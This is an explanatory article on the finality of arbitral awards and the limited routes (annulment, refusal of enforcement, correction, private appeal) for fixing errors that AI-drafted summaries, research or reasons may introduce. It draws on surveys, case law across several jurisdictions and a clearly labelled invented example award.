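# Catching errors in AI-assisted arbitration, where courts review little after the award

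## What makes an arbitral award final, and where does AI enter?

In arbitration, the parties to a legal dispute agree to take it to one or more arbitrators, usually private individuals, instead of a state court, and they agree in advance to be bound by the result. Companies arbitrate over late construction work, unpaid invoices and failed mergers. Employers and unions arbitrate over dismissals, and foreign investors arbitrate against states. The arbitrators' binding decision is called the award. Lawyers call an award final, meaning that courts in most countries will not review whether the arbitrators got the facts or the law right.

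That rule developed when people researched and wrote awards themselves. Arbitrators can now have an AI model summarise the file, look up the law or write a first draft of the reasons. If an error by the model gets into the award, it will usually stay there.

### From the contract clause to the award

An arbitration usually starts from a contract clause that the parties signed long before their dispute. Alexander, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *International Dispute Resolution Survey*, questioned 276 executives and lawyers who deal with cross-border disputes, and 58% of those who had arbitrated gave a contractual obligation as a reason. The clause commonly adopts the rules of an arbitration institution, such as the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris, and sets the number of arbitrators. If the clause calls for one arbitrator, the parties agree on someone or the institution picks.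 If it calls for three, each side normally nominates one, and the two nominees or the institution choose the presiding arbitrator. Most arbitrators are practising lawyers, retired judges or professors, but some are engineers or accountants.

The parties pay the arbitrators. Some institutions set fees by the hour, others by a scale that rises with the sum in dispute, and both sides pay deposits as the case proceeds. If an AI tool saves time, the parties pay less under an hourly rate, while under a scale the arbitrator earns the same fee for fewer hours. A judge has no such financial stake in speed. But arbitrators depend on reappointment, and a reputation for careless awards makes it less likely.

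A substantial award sets out the history of the procedure, the facts, each side's arguments, the arbitrators' reasons, and the orders on who pays what. The surveys below show that people's views on using AI differ widely from one part to another.

### Annulment at the seat, refusal abroad

A losing party that does not want to pay can ask the courts of the seat, the arbitration's legal home, to annul (cancel) the award. It can also oppose enforcement in the courts of a country where it has assets. Suppose a Korean seller and a Brazilian buyer arbitrate with London as their seat. English law governs the arbitration and English courts can annul the award, even if everyone attended by video from somewhere else. If the buyer loses, does not go to the English courts and does not pay, the seller can find the buyer's assets in Brazil and ask a Brazilian court to enforce the award. That court may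 refuse, but its refusal takes effect only in Brazil, and the seller may try again wherever else the buyer keeps money.

The treaty behind this second step is the New York Convention of 1958, which has 172 member states. Members agree to enforce foreign awards except on a short list of grounds. These concern the validity of the arbitration agreement, the fairness of the procedure, the arbitrators' powers and public policy, meaning the basic principles of the enforcing state's legal order. Annulment at the seat has a wider effect than a refusal to enforce, but French courts have enforced awards that the courts of the seat had annulled. Practitioners mostly dislike this practice. In the *2025 International Arbitration Survey* by White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, 61% of respondents thought an annulled award should not be enforceable elsewhere.

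Neither court conducts a merits review, which is a review of whether the decision was right. A litigant who loses in an ordinary trial court can usually appeal to judges who examine the law afresh and the facts with more restraint, and who may substitute their own decision. Few such appeals exist in arbitration. England allows an appeal on a point of English law unless the parties have excluded it, but judges give permission sparingly. *Lessons learned from around the world* (2026), a comparison of nine jurisdictions by the law firm CMS, reports that South African courts refuse to hear appeals on the merits even where the parties had agreed to allow them. In the United States, courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning at all, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

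Most awards never go before a judge, because the losing party complies voluntarily, whatever errors the award contains. Among the users whom Alexander and colleagues surveyed, 63% said that losing parties do so always or more than three-quarters of the time.

### Why parties and states accept this

Users choose arbitration partly because awards are final. In the same survey, 96% of those who had arbitrated rated finality important or crucial to their choice, the same share as for direct enforcement of the award and more than for impartiality (89%), speed (87%), cost (86%) or confidentiality (84%). Some of these reasons are parts of a single motive. Neither the Korean seller nor the Brazilian buyer wants to litigate in the other's home courts, so they choose a neutral panel. That panel is of little use unless its decision can be enforced in the country where the money is, and the decision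 is less useful if the loser can spend five years appealing it.

Most respondents were satisfied with arbitration's confidentiality (85%) and finality (78%), but only 54% were satisfied with its speed and 41% with its cost. Satisfaction with litigation was higher on both, at 68% for speed and 65% for cost. The sample was small and 86% of it was outside counsel, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, arbitration's users complain more about time and money, which AI tools are meant to save, than about wrong decisions.

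States have their own reasons to limit court review of awards. A state that enforces foreign awards gets the same treatment for its own companies abroad. Private tribunals take cases off public dockets at the parties' expense. Seats also compete for business. White & Case and Queen Mary University of London found that London (34%), Singapore (31%) and Hong Kong (31%) were the most popular seats, and interviewees explained their preferences by supportive local courts and a good record of upholding awards. Some interviewees viewed Paris less favorably because of recent annulments in corruption cases. A country might well lose arbitrations to other seats if its judges began to correct arbitrators' mistakes.

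In return, the parties give up the ordinary remedy for a wrong decision. If the award is confidential, they also give up outside readers, such as other lawyers, academics and journalists, who find many of the errors in published judgments. Only 39% of respondents to the same survey favoured publishing purely commercial awards, even with the names blacked out.

### The case for finality, and where it is weak

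Defenders of finality start from consent. They argue that the parties chose their decision-maker and accepted the risk of error, so a court that reopens the result gives the loser something the contract withheld. Parties who want a second look can agree to an appeal inside arbitration, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its competitor JAMS both offer as an option. CMS makes the usual practical argument that, because the grounds of challenge are narrow, the winner can be fairly confident that the dispute is over.

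They add that human arbitrators already misread contracts and overlook evidence, and that appeal judges do too. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Brown v. Allen* (1953) that if there were a higher court, it would reverse a good share of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

Suppose, for illustration, that arbitrators decide 10 cases in 100 wrongly. An appeal court then rehears all 100 and also errs in 10% of them, regardless of what the arbitrators decided. It corrects 9 of the 10 wrong awards but overturns 9 of the 90 right ones. Ten wrong results remain, and the parties have paid for two hearings. If the court erred in only 5% of cases, 5 wrong results would remain. A complete rehearing therefore reduces errors only by the difference between the two error rates. Real appeals probably do somewhat better, because losing parties appeal the doubtful cases and judges leave plausible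 decisions alone.

This defence of having no appeal holds as long as arbitrators are about as reliable as the judges who would review them. If arbitrators begin to sign AI-written drafts without reading them closely, their error rate will rise while the judges' rate will not, and the lack of an appeal will do more harm. AI could equally lower arbitrators' error rate. In the White & Case and Queen Mary survey, 39% of respondents named fewer human errors and inconsistencies as a main driver of AI use, while 51% named undetected AI errors and bias as a main obstacle.

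The consent argument is also incomplete, because the parties agreed to a particular person's judgment. One arbitrator told Cameron (2026), in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, that sound reasons are central to the job: "The parties have bargained for those reasons, not for AI's." Many people who arbitrate also did little bargaining. Bloomberg Government reports that workers' lawyers already see employment arbitration in the United States as tilted towards employers. The argument that the parties accepted the risk of error is weak when applied to an employee who signed a standard form.

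### Where AI enters the work

In a large case, AI can assist with nearly every step from the first filing to the signing of the award. Tools sort documents, extract names and dates to build a chronology, and condense hundreds of pages of pleadings and testimony. They also search for statutes, cases and earlier awards, compute damages and interest, and draft text, from routine procedural passages to the reasons for the award. Some of these functions are now built into products that arbitrators already had. The research service Jus Mundi launched an AI research agent in September 2025, and the Kluwer Arbitration database added AI summaries and conversational search two months later. The AAA offers its arbitrators a tool called AI Assist. Cain, Spence and colleagues (2026) advise lawyers to consider how such tools will summarise what they file.

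The AAA has gone furthest with its AI Arbitrator. It launched the system in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to a decision based on documents alone. The system assesses the evidence and the merits and drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The AAA says a case takes 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75, and expects to extend the system to consumer and employment disputes.

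It is much harder to say how many arbitrators use AI in ordinary cases, because the proceedings are confidential. The best direct count comes from American labour arbitration. In *Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators*, Katz and Gough (2025) surveyed 219 academy members in late 2024 and found that 13% had used generative AI in their work as neutrals. (A differently worded question gave 17%.) The academy is not typical of the profession, since the average member is well over 70, according to Cameron, a member of its AI study group. Cameron's own straw poll of 15 arbitrators in southern California had similar results. Twelve used no AI, one used it to summarise testimony or exhibits, and none said they had drafted awards with it. Arbitrators who let a model write their reasons have a strong motive not to disclose it, so these figures are better read as a minimum.

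The White & Case and Queen Mary survey is far larger, with 2,402 responses from October to December 2024, but its respondents come from across the field. Full-time arbitrators made up 17% of respondents, and another 14% split their time between arbitrating and acting as counsel. Of all respondents, 64% had used AI for factual or legal research in the previous five years, and 91% expected to in the next five. Most had never used it to draft submissions (72%) or evaluate legal arguments (71%).

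Survey respondents also said which tasks an arbitrator may properly give to AI, assuming the tribunal supervises the process and reviews the output. The table compares their answers with what the AI users among Katz and Gough's labour arbitrators had done with it. Fewer than thirty of those arbitrators had used AI, so 4% of the users is one person.

| Task | All respondents who call it appropriate | AI-using labour arbitrators who had done it |
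|---|---|---|
| Calculating damages, costs and interest | 77% | no figure |
| Summarising submissions, evidence or case law | 66% | 33% |
| Drafting procedural or standard parts | 60% | 17% |
| Assessing merits or accuracy of submissions and evidence | 31% | no figure |
| Drafting the reasons or the decision | 23% | 4% |
| Searching documents | no figure | 46% |
| Researching earlier awards | no figure | 29% |

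Respondents seem to distinguish clerical help from judgment and to regard arithmetic and summaries as clerical. But every damages expert interviewed for the survey had profound reservations about AI calculations, because nobody can inspect the method or assumptions behind the figure. One interviewee also objected to AI summaries: "Summarising the facts is part of the cognitive process of decision-making." This objection is serious because an arbitrator who reads a summary instead of the file relies on the model's selection of what matters. Even if the arbitrator then writes the reasons unaided, they may miss a point that would have changed the result.

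Both of these surveys are two years old. The 2026 evidence points to heavier use, mostly among lawyers. Alexander and colleagues, who collected answers during 2025 and included no arbitrators, found that 89% of those who used generative AI in arbitration used drafting and document-generation tools, while 35% used AI legal research tools. This is consistent with the 72% who had never drafted submissions with AI, because the 89% is a share of AI users only and the category includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a September study with Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who do not. Experience may have reassured them, or people who already trusted AI may have adopted it first. Better figures may come from an ICC task force, which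 began a survey in July on how people in the field use AI, according to CMS's *AI in Arbitration* (2026).

Counsel's use of AI can introduce errors into an award even if the arbitrator doesn't use AI. A lawyer can cite a fake case generated by an AI tool, and the arbitrator can copy the citation into the award. Only one of the AI users in the labour survey had used AI to review the cases that the parties cited.

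### What can go wrong

Six kinds of error recur, and a dispute over a late and defective building can illustrate them. The model may invent an authority, such as a case, article or quotation, to support a rule about delay. It may misread the contract and apply a cap on damages for delay to the defects as well. It may get a fact wrong, for instance by dating the builder's warning letter a month late. Its summary may omit an argument, such as the builder's fallback defence that the owner changed the plans, so that the arbitrator never rules on it. It may bring in material from outside the record, like a typical steel price from its training data that neither side had a chance to dispute. Or it may miscalculate a sum by counting an invoice twice or running interest from the wrong day.

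Any of these errors may be harmless. The ones that matter most are outcome-changing errors, without which the award would have decided the case differently. The type of error is a poor guide to whether it changed the outcome. An invented case may support a conclusion that would stand without it, while a misread liability cap can change the amount awarded by millions.

Invented authorities have had most of the attention. Cameron notes that by the end of 2025, courts around the world had written more than 700 decisions about AI-hallucinated content, about 90% of them in that year. Invented authorities stand out partly because anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute. Noticing the misread cap or the missing defence requires the contract and the pleadings, which hardly anyone in a confidential arbitration has except the parties, their lawyers and the arbitrators.

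## Which errors can still be corrected after the award?

A party that finds a mistake in its award, such as the misread damages cap in the building dispute, usually has one to three months to show that the mistake fits one of a few grounds set by statute. Hardly any of these grounds concern the quality of the decision. Slips such as addition errors have a separate, shorter procedure. Some parties have also agreed to a private appeal.

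### The lists of grounds

Countries word their lists differently, but many of them go back to Article V of the *New York Convention* (1958), which covers the enforcement of foreign awards. A court may refuse enforcement only if:

- a party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- the losing party had no proper notice of the case or was otherwise "unable to present his case";
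- the award decides something that the parties did not submit to arbitration;
- the make-up of the panel or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it;
- the enforcing country does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute; or
- enforcement would violate that country's public policy.

Judges can refuse on their own initiative to enforce an award if it violates public policy or if the law bars arbitration of that kind of dispute. The losing party has to prove any other ground for refusal. The guide for judges from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) describes this burden of proof and the exhaustive list of grounds as key features of the Convention.

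The Convention leaves annulment to the law of the seat. Many seats, including Singapore, have based that law on the Model Law, a template statute. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in 1985 and amended it in 2006. Its drafters took the annulment grounds in Article 34 almost unchanged from the Convention, according to Aceris Law's *Annulment of Arbitral Awards*. They dropped only the ground about awards that are not yet binding or that a court has already annulled. Under the Model Law, a party has three months from receiving the award to apply for annulment.

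US federal courts may vacate an award under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, now *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024), if a party procured it by corruption, fraud or undue means, or if an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial. They may also vacate it if the arbitrators refused to hear material evidence, otherwise misbehaved in a way that prejudiced a party, exceeded their powers or failed to produce a definite award.

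In English law, three sections of the *Arbitration Act 1996* set out the grounds for challenging an award. Section 67 covers awards that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction to make. Section 68 covers "serious irregularity", which Parliament defined as nine kinds of failing, including unfair treatment of a party, failure to deal with an issue the parties raised, and fraud. The applicant must also show that the irregularity has caused or will cause substantial injustice. The committee behind the Act meant section 68 as a "long-stop" for extreme cases, according to a quotation in *Challenging arbitration awards* by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. Section 69 allows an appeal on a point of law. All three sections have a 28-day time limit.

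Parliament revised the scheme in the *Arbitration Act 2025*, which applies to arbitrations begun since 1 August 2025. Sections 68 and 69 kept their wording. A judge who upholds a jurisdiction challenge under section 67 can now send the award back to the arbitrators. Court rules may also stop a party that took part in the arbitration from raising new arguments or repeating its evidence. The law firm Reed Smith describes this as a change from a full rehearing to a review. If a party spots an error and asks the arbitrators for a relevant correction, the 28 days for challenging the award in court now start when they make or refuse the correction, rather than on the date of the award.

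### Why a wrong decision is usually not a ground

In the earlier example, the arbitrator applied a cap on delay damages to defects as well. The arbitration clause was valid and both sides had their hearing. The meaning of the cap was one of the questions they submitted, so the arbitrator had the power to decide it, even wrongly. No country counts the correct reading of a liability cap among its basic principles, so the award stands.

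In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), one side argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by misreading an arbitration clause. Justice Elena Kagan answered for a unanimous US Supreme Court that an arbitrator's construction of a contract holds, "however good, bad, or ugly". Arbitrators exceed their powers if they ignore the contract and impose their own idea of fairness, but not if they try to interpret it and get it wrong.

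Section 69 of the English Act is the only real exception on the four lists, and it is narrow. A party needs the court's permission to appeal unless the other side agrees. The court gives permission only on a question that the arbitrators were asked to decide and that substantially affects a party's rights. The arbitrators' answer must be "obviously wrong" or, if the question is of general public importance, at least open to serious doubt. The court must also think it just to step in even though the parties chose arbitration.

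Many parties have waived their right to appeal under section 69, often without much thought. The rules of the ICC and of the London Court of International Arbitration contain a general waiver of recourse, which English judges treat as an agreement to exclude the appeal. An agreement that the arbitrators need not give reasons has the same effect. The appeal also covers only questions of English law, so no English court will correct a London arbitrator's misreading of a contract under Korean law.

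Errors of fact are even less likely to be corrected, because a judge hearing a section 69 appeal must take the facts as the award states them. If an AI summary dates the builder's warning letter a month late and the arbitrator adopts that date, the judge will apply the law to the wrong date.

### US parties cannot add grounds by contract

In the United States, parties worried about AI errors cannot use their arbitration clause to expand court review under the Federal Arbitration Act. The Supreme Court decided this in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008, opinion on FindLaw).

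Hall Street leased a manufacturing site in Oregon to Mattel. After tests found a toxic solvent in the well water, Hall Street demanded that Mattel pay for the clean-up. They agreed to arbitrate, on condition that the federal trial court would overturn the award if the arbitrator's conclusions of law were wrong or the findings of fact lacked substantial evidence. The arbitrator decided for Mattel because he thought a state law on drinking water quality was about human health and so was not an environmental law under the lease. Applying the agreed standard, the trial judge ruled that this was a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then decided for Hall Street.

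The Supreme Court nevertheless held, six to three, that the clause could not widen review under the Federal Arbitration Act. Justice David Souter relied mostly on the Act's text, under which a court "must" confirm an award unless a statutory ground applies. Those grounds describe extreme conduct such as fraud and corruption, which has little in common with an ordinary mistake of law. Souter added that wider review would allow "full-bore legal and evidentiary appeals" and make arbitration a mere prelude to litigation.

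Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that Congress had passed the Act to make courts respect arbitration agreements, and that the majority was refusing to enforce a reasonable one. This is a strong objection, because finality is usually defended on the ground that the parties consented to it, and Hall Street and Mattel, both commercial parties, had consented to something less. The majority reasoned that Congress had set the terms on which federal courts offer their quick confirmation procedure, and that private parties cannot rewrite them.

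The judgment still allows parties to seek wider review under state law, and the highest courts of California and Texas have since enforced clauses that provide for it in those states' courts. The Supreme Court also left undecided whether "manifest disregard of the law" is a separate ground for overturning an award, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards*. Federal appeals courts have split on that question. Even where courts accept this ground, it applies only if the arbitrator knew the governing rule and ignored it, so it does not cover an arbitrator who trusts an AI draft and never learns the correct rule.

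### Public policy and the way a decision was reached

Public policy is the most flexible ground on the lists, and losing parties often try it. The drafters of the Convention deliberately left it undefined, according to the International Bar Association (2015), whose country reports describe how courts have interpreted it. Judges nearly everywhere read it narrowly. In a 1974 case about an Egyptian paper mill, a US appeals court held that it covers only violations of a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice".

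Courts can review how the arbitrators reached their decision, and fraud is the clearest case. In 2017 a London panel ordered Nigeria to pay Process and Industrial Developments, a small offshore company, $6.6 billion over a failed gas project. With interest, the debt had passed $11 billion by October 2023, when the English High Court upheld Nigeria's challenge under section 68. The judge, Robin Knowles, found that the company had bribed a Nigerian official around the time of the contract and kept paying her during the arbitration to conceal the bribery. He also found that the company's founder had given the panel false evidence about how the contract came about, and that the company had obtained and used Nigeria's confidential legal papers. The court later annulled the award. Nigeria had brought its challenge years after the 28-day deadline, and got an extension only because of the fraud it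 had begun to uncover.

The remedy worked, but it depended on the winner having been dishonest. A lawyer who cites an AI-invented case without looking it up is careless but not fraudulent, whereas one who cites it knowing it is fake might well allow the other side to challenge the award for fraud.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *DJP and others v DJO* (2025) is closer to what happens with an AI draft. Three contractors on an Indian freight railway had claimed extra payment after a rise in the minimum wage. The presiding arbitrator was also presiding over two similar arbitrations against the same railway company, with different colleagues on each panel. At least 212 of the 451 paragraphs in the contractors' award were copied from the awards in those two cases.

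The first judge to hear the challenge, in *DJO v DJP* (2024), found errors that revealed the copying. The award discussed calculations that the railway company had never put forward in this arbitration. It cited authorities that neither side had mentioned, about 60 by the contractors' own count. It quoted another contract's price-adjustment clause and used that contract's formula. It also applied Indian instead of Singapore arbitration law to interest and costs. The contractors answered that the copying was a shortcut and that none of the errors had affected the result.

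The judge annulled the award for breach of natural justice, the common-law term for a fair hearing before an unbiased decision-maker. The Court of Appeal agreed. According to Arbitration Law Monthly's summary of the appeal, *Rules of natural justice*, the copying created an appearance of bias, kept the parties from addressing material that the arbitrators relied on, and put the other two arbitrators on an unequal footing with their president. The railway company had also argued public policy, but natural justice is a separate ground in Singapore's statute, and the first judge did not need to decide the public policy argument.

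A wrong clause or statute is an ordinary error of law and would not normally have been enough to annul the award, but in this case the errors counted as evidence of how the arbitrators had worked. An award that an arbitrator pastes together from AI output could contain the same kind of evidence, such as arguments nobody made and authorities nobody cited.

The comparison has limits. The appearance of bias came from the president's knowledge of two earlier cases, and an AI model that drafts one award has no obvious equivalent. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, which acted in the case, points out that copying does not always breach natural justice and that the source of the copied material matters. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell note in *Arbitration* that the copying came to light because the same railway company was the respondent in each case. The company had all three awards and could compare them,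 but an AI draft leaves no earlier award to compare.

### May a judge test the reasons against the evidence?

A court would catch many AI errors if it checked whether an award's reasons fit the evidence. A Madrid court did something close to this in 2023, but Spain's Constitutional Court overruled it in June 2026.

The dispute concerned a planned chain of hotels. Looping, a Spanish hotel company, and Tempus, an investor from Luxembourg, signed their agreement in February 2020, and Tempus pulled out within weeks as the pandemic spread. The arbitrators found Tempus in breach and awarded Looping about €275,000 for its expenses. They took three paragraphs to reject a claim for more than €30 million in lost profits, writing that the business had lost money, that the pandemic had disrupted the plan, and that profits from such a venture were speculative. They did not discuss the two sides' expert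 reports.

The High Court of Justice of Madrid annulled that part of the award as contrary to public policy. The majority accepted that arbitrators need not discuss every piece of evidence, but held that an award that did not refer to the expert evidence at all only appeared to give reasons.

In *Sentencia 49/2026* (2026), the Constitutional Court reversed this decision and restored the award. A judge may check whether an award contains reasons that make the decision understandable, and annul it if they are absent or a sham, but may not assess whether the reasons are sufficient, persuasive or well connected to the evidence. The court called this a binary test. The Madrid judges had substituted their own assessment for the arbitrators' by demanding a link between each finding and the evidence.

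Defenders of finality can point out that the parties waited more than three years after the February 2023 award to learn that it was valid. The Madrid court's approach would also have encouraged every disappointed party to complain that the arbitrators had overlooked an expert.

The binary test gives almost no protection against a bad AI draft. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any result, including a wrong one, so an award based on its text will rarely lack reasons. The Madrid judges' test would catch more of these awards, because reasons that never address the evidence are a plausible sign that nobody read the evidence.

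The same judgment also dealt with two objections that came too late. The Madrid judges had faulted the arbitrators for refusing to have the experts confront each other, and for not repeating the hearings when a new president joined who had not heard the experts in person. Looping had not protested about either during the arbitration, so under Spanish law it had lost the right to object. Other arbitration laws have similar rules, so a party that learns during the case that the arbitrator is using AI should object at once if it disapproves.

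### Public policy and what was decided

Substantive public policy concerns the content of the decision. Typical violations are awards that enforce a contract to pay a bribe or order a party to break an embargo. In 2012 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled an award that let FIFA, the world football body, threaten the Brazilian player Francelino da Silva Matuzalem with an unlimited ban if he did not pay his former club more than €11 million. The court held that such a penalty excessively restricted his personal freedom.

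An AI error would count only if it led to such a result. A builder can lose a whole claim because of a misread notice clause without the outcome offending anyone's basic principles. But some protective laws that govern ordinary business also count as public policy, above all EU competition law, which the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this way in *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999). If an AI draft misstates competition law and the award upholds an illegal cartel agreement, courts in the EU have to intervene.

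The Court of Justice went further for sports arbitration in *RFC Seraing v FIFA* (2025). Seraing, a Belgian football club, had sold an investor part of the economic rights in its players, which FIFA's rules forbid. FIFA fined the club and barred it from registering players for several transfer windows. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, a tribunal in Lausanne that FIFA's rules require clubs to use, largely upheld the penalty. Swiss judges rejected the club's challenge, and Belgian courts then had to decide whether the award bound them.

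The Court of Justice held that the award could not be binding until a member state's court had been able to examine in depth whether it complied with EU public policy, including the rules on competition and free movement. The examination must cover how the arbitrators interpreted those rules and applied them to the facts. The court reasoned that Seraing had no real choice about arbitration, because a club that wants to play professional football must accept FIFA's arbitration clause. Where companies freely agree to arbitrate, the consent argument for finality is stronger, and the court still accepts a more limited review.

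An employee who signs a standard form may have little more choice than Seraing did, but the judgment does not extend to such employees. Even in sport, it opens only questions of EU public policy to review. An award is no easier to challenge than before if the tribunal gets a player's transfer date wrong or misreads a bonus clause.

### Slips, omissions and a return to the same arbitrators

Arbitrators can correct small errors themselves if someone notices in time. Under Article 33 of the Model Law, a party has 30 days from receiving the award to ask for the correction of computation, clerical or typographical errors. In England, under section 57 of the *Arbitration Act 1996*, a party has 28 days from the date of the award to ask the arbitrators to correct clerical mistakes and accidental slips or clear up ambiguities. The arbitrators can also make corrections without being asked. If they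 overlooked an entire claim, such as one for interest, a party can ask for an additional award. An overlooked defence does not qualify, because a defence is not a claim.

It can be difficult to tell a slip from a mistaken judgment. Slips include adding figures wrongly, but usually not omitting a figure that should have been counted. In 2018, after an arbitration over the finances of his divorce, an English husband argued that the arbitrator had made a clerical error by leaving rent from lodgers out of the wife's income. The arbitrator refused to reopen the figures, replying that the complaint was more fundamental than a slip, according to the court judgment published by The National Archives.

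AI drafts complicate this distinction. A slip is normally something the arbitrator did not mean to write, but if a model wrote a sentence of the award and the arbitrator never read it closely, it is hard to say what the arbitrator meant. An arbitrator who honestly said "I did not intend that" might be able to correct the passage. Few arbitrators will want to say so, however, because it would also be an admission, and section 68 lists an irregularity that the arbitrators admit as a ground for challenging the award.

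US federal judges can directly correct an "evident material miscalculation of figures" in an award under Section 11 of the Federal Arbitration Act, *9 U.S.C. § 11* (2023). In *Mid-Atlantic Capital Corp. v. Bien* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the miscalculation must appear on the face of the award, as Burr & Forman's *Face of the Award Limits Modification of Arbitrators' Miscalculation* explains. Arbitrators in many American cases don't have to give reasons unless the parties ask for them, and if an award states only a total, no one can tell from it that the addition was wrong.

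For more serious defects, a court can return the award to the arbitrators instead of annulling it. Article 34 of the Model Law lets a judge suspend the case, at a party's request, while the arbitrators fix the defect. English judges may annul an award only if returning it would be inappropriate. Returning the award saves the parties a new arbitration, and it works well when a panel has forgotten to rule on a point.

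Sending an award back to the arbitrator is less attractive if the problem is how the arbitrator works. Someone who signed an AI draft without checking it would have to reconsider the case after committing to a result. An English judge had a related concern in 2015, after arbitrators had awarded the technology company Raytheon about £224 million against the Home Office without dealing with important issues. He did not doubt their professionalism, but he annulled the award rather than ask the same arbitrators to reconsider.

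### Private appeals

Parties can have the merits of an award reviewed by agreeing to an appeal before other arbitrators. JAMS has offered such appeals since 2003 and the American Arbitration Association since 2013. Both sides must consent, and they normally do so in the contract, because a party that has just won has little reason to agree.

An AAA appeal panel can correct a material and prejudicial error of law or a clearly erroneous finding of fact. A JAMS panel instead applies the standard that an ordinary appeal court in that jurisdiction would use. Parties have 30 days to file an appeal under the AAA procedure and 14 days under the JAMS procedure. The AAA expects the whole appeal to take about three months, usually on written argument alone. The panel's decision then becomes the final award, and the courts review it on the same narrow grounds as any other award. *Hall Street* does not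 bar these clauses, because they do not expand review by the federal courts.

An appeal of this kind could catch a misread liability cap or a finding that contradicts the documents, errors that courts in most places would leave alone. It is less certain to catch a gap in the evidence that an AI summary failed to mention, unless the losing side points it out. Neither organisation appears to publish how many appeals its panels hear. Parties probably seldom use these appeals, because they have to plan for them years before they know whether they will need one, and because a second panel of up to three arbitrators is too expensive for a small claim.

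### An invented award with five errors

The following case is invented, but its errors are all of kinds that AI drafts contain. A builder laying the foundations of a warehouse near London hits rock and claims £90,000 for the extra work. Under the contract, the builder loses such a claim unless it gives notice within 28 days of discovering the cause. The builder gave notice on day 45, and the owner objects that this was too late. The builder replies that the owner gave up this objection by continuing to pay the monthly bills. The owner disagrees, and adds that the parties later signed a fixed-price deal covering all the groundwork.

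A sole arbitrator has an AI model draft the award and signs it without a close check. The draft contains these errors:

1. It cites an invented case for the rule that an owner who keeps paying the bills can no longer object to late notice. English law requires more than that.
2. It misreads the notice clause and counts the 28 days from the end of the foundation work, so the notice seems to be on time.
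3. It prices 200 cubic metres of concrete at £190 each, a "market rate" from the model's training data. The invoices in evidence show £150.
4. It never mentions the fixed-price deal.
5. It adds £38,000 for concrete and £37,000 for labour and machinery and orders the owner to pay £85,000 instead of £75,000.

The table shows the owner's routes for correcting an error in three places. It assumes that the parties have no private appeal and that the award sets out its reasons and figures. The English entries draw on work by Quadrant Chambers, a set of London barristers, that sorts arbitrators' mistakes by the statutory section that applies to them.

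| Error | Seat in London | Seat in a Model Law country | US federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Section 69, if the legal rule is wrong and the parties kept the appeal; possibly section 68, if the owner had no chance to answer the case | Possibly, as a denial of the chance to present one's case | Probably none |
| Misread notice clause | Section 69 only, with the court's permission | None | None |
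| Concrete price from outside the record | Section 68, if it caused substantial injustice | Possibly, as a denial of the chance to present one's case | Possibly, as "misbehavior" that prejudiced the owner |
| Ignored fixed-price deal | Section 68, for failure to deal with an issue | Possibly, if the court treats it as a breach of fair hearing | Probably none |
| Wrong sum | Section 57 correction by the arbitrator within 28 days | Article 33 correction by the arbitrator within 30 days | Section 11 correction by the court, or by the arbitrator if the applicable rules allow it |

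The word "possibly" is there because Model Law countries differ on how badly an arbitrator must neglect a party's case before their courts annul the award. The courts usually also require that the neglect could have changed the result. The first row has a real example in the ARIHQ dispute, where a Québec court annulled an award that cited invented cases.

Under section 69 the judge would decide whether the rule about monthly bills is correct, not whether the case cited for it exists. If the model had invented a case to support a correct rule, the owner would have nothing to appeal. The draft rejects the late-notice defence for two reasons, the invented case and the misread clause, and either is enough alone. The owner must therefore overturn both to win on notice. Otherwise, the court can refuse permission to appeal because the answer would make no difference to the result.

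The remedies are uneven. Correcting the addition, which is easy everywhere, reduces the debt from £85,000 to £75,000. Replacing the outside price with the invoice price would reduce it further, to £67,000, but few judges would call £8,000 a substantial injustice. If the arbitrator had applied the notice rule correctly, or had considered the fixed-price deal and found that it covered this work, the owner would owe nothing. In a Model Law country, the owner's best hope of reaching that result is to argue that the arbitrator ignored the deal. In a US federal court, there is probably no way to reach it.

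The owner has the most options in London, but lawyers' fees for a High Court challenge could easily approach the £75,000 still in dispute. A challenge under section 68 would probably fail, and an appeal under section 69 requires permission, so a sensible owner might ask for the £10,000 correction and pay the rest.

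## How often are awards annulled, and what do the rates measure?

English courts probably correct about one London award in a hundred. Nobody publishes that figure, so this estimate combines separate counts of awards, challenges and court decisions. One law firm found that 38% of challenges in England succeed and another found 4%, mostly because they counted different things. Neither rate measures how many awards are wrong.

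### Success rates at the main seats

The broadest recent comparison is the law firm Reed Smith's *International Arbitration Report 2025* (2025), which is based on published court decisions on annulment in eight jurisdictions, mostly from 2018 to 2024. The table shows its findings. The case counts for Bahrain and for the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own courts, come from Global Legal Post's *Successful challenges to arbitral awards remain low globally*.

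| Seat | Decisions counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 178 | 38% |
| Hong Kong | 27 | 33% |
| Singapore | about 100 | 23% |
| France | 222 | 17% |
| Dubai and Abu Dhabi (local courts) | 92 | 11% |
| Bahrain | 131 | 8% |
| New York | 52 | 8% |
| Dubai International Financial Centre | 11 | 0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The French decisions go back to June 2011, and the New York decisions concern only awards with a foreign element. In Dubai and Abu Dhabi, the firm looked only at the highest courts. Hong Kong's 33% includes three awards that judges sent back to the arbitrators. That rate is based on 27 cases, so a single decision moves it by almost four percentage points.

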